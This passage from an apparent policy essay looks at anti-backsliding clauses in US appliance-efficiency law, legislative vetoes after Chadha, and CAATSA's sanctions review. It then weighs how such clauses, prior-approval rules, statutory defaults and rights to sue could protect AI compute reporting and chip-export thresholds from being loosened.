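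The ruling does not bind courts in other parts of the country, but its reasoning has probably become harder to reject. In 2004 the judges had to explain at length why they did not have to defer to the department's reading of the clause. After *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to such readings.

### The rollbacks of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the Energy Department announced plans to eliminate or reduce 47 regulations. The Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026) counts 24 actions on energy and water standards, including 21 proposed rules and two final ones, which repealed a definition of "showerhead" and withdrew a decision to cover miscellaneous gas products.

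The department has offered several arguments that the clause does not stop it. One is that the clause protects only the levels Congress wrote into the statute. *Abraham* is strong evidence against that reading, because the court would not let the department lower its own standard from SEER 13 to 12, even though 12 was still above the statutory level. Legal Planet also argues that the text forbids the rollbacks.

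Another argument is that the clause does not cover products missing from the statute's list. In the Federal Register (2025), the department asked for comments on whether the clause applies to battery chargers, which it said did not appear to be on the list and had no statutory minimum. *Abraham* does not settle this because it concerned central air conditioners, which Congress had listed by name. An AI law could have the same weakness if its clause protected the numerical threshold but let an agency redefine "frontier model" or change how developers count operations.

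So far the clause seems to have prevented the formal repeal of standards. An official of the Appliance Standards Awareness Project, which campaigns for efficiency standards, said in The Western Journal's *Biden's DOE Set Invasive Rules Over Your Stove, Furnace, and Washer* after August 2026 that the department had not finalised the repeal of any of the 17 product standards it proposed to rescind. *DOE Energy Efficiency Rollbacks Portend Clashes With States* (Lev, Hodges and Neal, 2026) reports that in November the department was still considering the cutbacks.

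The clause may not be the only obstacle to weakening appliance standards. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump administration moves to gut energy efficiency rules for home appliances* reports that Democratic-led states were ready to sue, and that trade groups opposed the rollbacks because manufacturers had already invested in efficient products. AI developers would have less reason to defend a reporting threshold, because it does not require them to build new factories.

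The Department of Energy has had more success with methods the clause does not mention. Its *Enforcement Policy Statement* (2026) on commercial water heaters, issued on 5 May, promises not to seek civil penalties over certain gas models made in the year from 6 October 2026, when a stricter standard took effect. A similar statement of 24 April covers small pool-pump motors made over about 18 months from September 2027. Both standards stay in the Code, so the department can say it has not prescribed a weaker one. Unlike Commerce's promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, these promises have end dates.

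Enforcement has not stopped altogether. Mondaq's *DOE's Energy Star Takeover And Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift* found little public sign of it for 14 months, until the department sued an air-conditioner company in March 2026 over a penalty imposed under Biden.

Gas trade groups have also asked the Energy Department to move the compliance deadlines for commercial water heaters and home furnaces, originally October 2026 and December 2028, to January 2030, according to Bloomberg Law's *Energy Department Considers Delaying Two Efficiency Deadlines* (2026). They cited the department's own plans for new rules as a reason to wait (Federal Register, 2026). The court in *Abraham* warned that moving a rule's effective date can amount to rescinding the standard. But both delays in that case moved the date on which the Code changed, not the date by which manufacturers had to comply, so the ruling does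 not settle whether the department may postpone a compliance deadline.

Courts can remove a standard that the department is not allowed to weaken. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled for seven Republican-led states that had challenged a 2024 efficiency standard for stoves and ovens. The court held that the Biden administration had wrongly used a fast-track procedure meant for uncontroversial rules, according to KSL's *US appeals court voids Biden-era efficiency rule for stoves, ovens*. Farah (2026) reports in *Court nixes Biden-era efficiency rule for cooking appliances* that the judges also ordered the department to reconsider the rule.

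Two months earlier, the Supreme Court had set aside a ruling that upheld the furnace and water-heater standards and told the lower court to reconsider the case. Law360's *High Court Reopens Review Of DOE Furnace Efficiency Rules* attributes the order to the administration's intention to revise the rules, while Freedman (2026), in *Supreme Court sends furnace case back to appeals court*, attributes it to an incomplete legal review. Either way, a new administration can help undo a protected standard by not defending it in court.

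An administration can also make it harder for later ones to tighten standards. In July 2026 the Department of Energy proposed new conditions for setting appliance standards. Its *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026) presents them as a permanent end to costly mandates. A new standard would have to cut a product's energy use by 10% or save at least 2 quadrillion British thermal units over 30 years. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project calls the proposal an obstacle course for later administrations, but they could repeal it, as the Biden administration did with a similar rule from 2020.

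### Why Congress cannot keep a veto for itself

Congress could also let an agency loosen a threshold but reserve a right to object. Until 1983 it often reserved such a right through a legislative veto, a vote by one or both houses that cancelled an executive decision without going to the President.

The Supreme Court ended the practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa. The House of Representatives overruled the judge by a resolution, as the immigration statute allowed. The Court held that the resolution changed Chadha's legal rights and was therefore lawmaking, which under the Constitution requires a vote of both houses and presentation to the President to sign or veto.

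Suppose a statute let the Commerce Department raise an AI threshold unless the House objected within 60 days. After *Chadha*, the House's objection would have no legal force. (The European Union has no such rule, so either the Parliament or the Council can block a change to the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by objecting within three months.)

Two lawful versions remain, and they differ in what happens if Congress does nothing.

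| Version | If Congress does nothing | What defenders of the threshold need |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce may raise it unless Congress enacts a disapproval | The threshold goes up | Both houses and the President's signature, or two-thirds of each house |
| Commerce may raise it only if Congress enacts an approval | The threshold stays | Enough votes to block the approval in one house |

A president who wants a higher threshold will veto a resolution disapproving it, so defenders of the existing threshold would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. Under prior approval, a majority in either house is enough to keep the threshold. This is lawful because Congress never gave Commerce the power to raise the threshold alone, so withholding approval cancels nothing. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, argued in a lecture published in 1984 that Congress could recover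 much of the old legislative veto this way if it guaranteed each proposal a prompt vote.

### Russia sanctions

Congress chose the weaker version in the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA) of 2017. Many members feared that Trump would lift sanctions that Barack Obama had imposed on Russia by executive order, so the act kept those orders in force by statute. Congress could have done the same with the reporting duties in Biden's 2023 order on AI.

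Section 216 requires the President to report to Congress before ending or waiving certain Russia sanctions, or issuing a licence that significantly alters policy towards Russia. He must then wait 30 days, or 60 in summer, unless Congress approves sooner. He may not go ahead if Congress enacts a law disapproving the action. Trump signed the act but objected that parts of section 216 conflicted with *Chadha*, because they let Congress extend the wait without passing a law. He said he still expected to honour the waiting periods.

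The main test of section 216 came in December 2018, when the Treasury announced that it would lift sanctions on the aluminium producer Rusal and two other companies linked to the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska. The House voted 362 to 53 to disapprove. In the Senate, the vote to advance a disapproval was 57 to 42, three short of the 60 needed to end debate. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in January 2019. If section 216 had required prior approval, the administration would have had to win over a Senate in which most members opposed lifting them.

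Congress's review under Section 216 also covers only sanctions relief. Another part of the act required sanctions on anyone doing significant business with Russia's arms industry, but when that requirement took effect in January 2018, the State Department told Congress that no sanctions were needed yet. Congress had nothing to review under Section 216 because the administration was not lifting any sanctions.

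### Proposals for AI

There appear to be few proposals to apply such clauses to AI thresholds. Most writing on updating compute thresholds is about keeping them accurate, and assumes that the agency in charge will want to do so.

Among the American bills, GAIN AI comes closest to having an anti-backsliding clause, but only because it grants no power to relax its chip criteria. It has no express ban on loosening for a court to interpret. SAFE Chips and OVERWATCH would eventually let executive officials loosen the figures. None of the three bills would require Congress to approve a looser number.

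Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission may remove a use from the list of high-risk AI only if the use no longer poses significant risks and the removal does not lower the overall level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. A similar clause limits changes to the conditions under which a listed use is exempt from the high-risk rules. The act has no such clause for its compute threshold, which the Commission can raise or lower to reflect the state of the art.

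The European wording protects a result rather than a number. This suits AI better than the appliance clause does, but a court would find it harder to apply. SEER 12 is clearly below SEER 13, but lawyers could argue at length about whether raising a threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations lowers the level of protection.

### Objections to one-way clauses

An anti-backsliding clause binds the agency but leaves Congress free to change the law, so it does not let one legislature bind the next. In 2025 Congress and Trump used the Congressional Review Act to cancel three stricter efficiency standards, for some gas water heaters, walk-in coolers and freezers, and commercial refrigerators. In February 2026 the House passed a bill that would let the Energy Department revoke standards, according to the Congressional Research Service.

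Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule go further and reject the principle behind the objection. In *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002), they argue that nothing in the Constitution stops a legislature from passing a statute that its successors cannot repeal by the ordinary procedure. They point out that legislatures already constrain their successors by borrowing money and signing long contracts, and that constitutions let past majorities bind later ones far more tightly.

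John Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in 2003 that this would let a temporary majority lock in its policies after voters had rejected it. Courts have agreed with them. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), for instance, the Supreme Court repeated that a later Congress remains free to repeal an earlier statute. Defenders of an AI threshold do not need to bind Congress, because a clause that bound only the executive would have been enough to require a congressional vote in January 2025.

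A better objection is that the clause rewards last-minute rules. SEER 13 appeared in the *Federal Register* after the officials who wrote it had left office, yet it bound their successors. If the export act had contained a similar clause, Biden's officials could have locked in worldwide chip quotas a week before Trump's inauguration. The lookback provision of the Congressional Review Act partly answers this objection, because it gives a new Congress time to cancel late rules, though it can cancel each rule only as a whole. All three efficiency standards cancelled in 2025 dated from around the end of Biden's term.

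Agencies may also hesitate to tighten a standard that they cannot loosen again. Appliance standards offer mixed evidence of this. In 2021 the Energy Department was late with 33 rulemakings, about half of its standards, but it attributed the delays to its workload, and the backlog began in the 1990s. It also completed 26 rulemakings between 2013 and 2017 under the same clause. Congress counters hesitation by requiring a review every six years, and an AI law could do the same. The law could also let an agency try a stricter threshold for two years, after which the old one would return unless the agency confirmed the change.

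The risk of permanent mistakes is more serious for AI than for appliances. An efficiency standard usually gets easier to meet as technology improves, but a compute threshold covers more developers as computing gets cheaper, so the agency is more likely to need to loosen it. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, and if the price halves it costs $7 million. If an agency lowered its threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations and then found that the newly covered models were harmless, an anti-backsliding clause would stop it from raising the threshold again. Such a clause would have stopped the Clinton administration from raising the supercomputer thresholds in the 1990s, when ordinary office machines were overtaking them.

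Exceptions can reduce this risk. The Clean Water Act generally forbids officials to weaken the limits in a pollution permit when they renew it, but allows it for listed reasons such as new information or a technical mistake. The Western Journal reports that a bill from Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, would allow weaker appliance standards on "clear and convincing evidence" that they were necessary for certain reasons, including keeping out foreign competitors. That reason has little to do with correcting mistakes. Each exception gives an administration that wants to weaken a standard another argument for doing so, so prior approval by Congress is probably the safer way to correct an AI threshold.

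### Four designs tested

The table compares the designs by applying each to the two reversals of 2025, as if Congress had already put it into the relevant statute. In January Trump revoked the reporting thresholds for AI developers, and in May Commerce announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

| Design | Revocation, January 2025 | Non-enforcement, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number in the statute | Blocked, if the statute puts the duty directly on developers | Not blocked |
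| One-way clause | Blocked, if the clause covers repeal, binds the President and protects the interim figures | Not blocked |
| Prior approval | Blocked until Congress approves | Blocked only if the clause expressly covers non-enforcement |
| Default that applies when no rule exists | The threshold ends, but the statutory default replaces it | Not blocked |

Whether a statutory threshold binds developers directly depends on its wording. If a statute had required every developer above 10²⁶ operations to report, the duty would have survived the revocation of Biden's order. But the order told the Commerce Department to require reports, and a statute worded the same way would have kept the number without obliging developers to report until Commerce asked.

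A one-way clause copied from the appliance law would probably have failed in January. That clause takes effect when an agency publishes a final standard, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had only proposed its reporting rule. The interim figures were in an executive order, and the appliance clause binds a cabinet secretary, not the President. Congress would have had to name both officials and write a starting number into the law, as it did with SEER 10.

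A clause requiring Congress's prior approval would have forced a vote on the revocation, but might not have changed the result. Republicans held both houses in January 2025, so they could have approved the revocation within weeks under a fast-track procedure. Without that procedure, 41 senators could have blocked it by refusing to end debate. The clause would protect a threshold better from January 2027, when Democrats are due to take over the House.

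A default threshold in the statute protects well against outright repeal but poorly against a token regulation. If the statute had applied a threshold of 10²⁶ operations whenever no regulation was in force, Trump would have gained little by revoking the order. But Commerce could have issued a regulation with a threshold of 10³⁰ operations, and the default would not have applied. Congress can prevent this by combining the default with a one-way clause.

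Almost none of these clauses would have made a difference in May, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS left the rule in the Code, so a ban on amending its numbers would not have applied, nor would a default that takes effect when a rule is missing. Only a clause that explicitly required prior approval for general non-enforcement policies would have covered the announcement, and BIS could still have stopped opening cases without announcing it.

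A fixed number or a default can bind companies without any help from the executive, and many will comply because their lawyers and lenders insist on it. One-way and prior-approval clauses bind officials, so they depend on someone being able to sue when officials ignore them, including when officials formally repeal a standard. NRDC and the states could sue in *Abraham* because the appliance law lets anyone adversely affected by a rule challenge it in an appeals court. The export act rules out the usual lawsuit against a regulation, so a one-way clause added to it would have little force unless Congress also created a right to sue.

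To guard against non-enforcement, all four designs need both a duty to enforce and a right to sue. A duty alone may achieve nothing. The immigration statutes in *United States v. Texas* already used the word "shall" in requiring officials to arrest certain people, but the states still lacked standing because they had not suffered a sufficient injury of their own to bring the case.

Congress cannot give standing to someone who has suffered no concrete harm, but it can create rights whose denial counts as a concrete harm. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters challenge the commission's refusal to make a lobbying group disclose its finances, because the law entitled the public to that information. An AI statute that required developers to publish their safety reports could give readers a similar claim, but the reports under Biden's order could not have,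 because they were confidential.

Congress could also let private parties enforce a threshold. The appliance law already allows any person to sue a manufacturer that violates a consumer standard, so a rival that paid for more efficient equipment does not have to wait for the Energy Department to act. Under a similar provision for chips, an exporter that lost sales by obeying a quota could sue a competitor that ignored it, whether or not BIS acted. However, a court might hesitate to punish a company that had relied on the government's promise not to enforce the rule.
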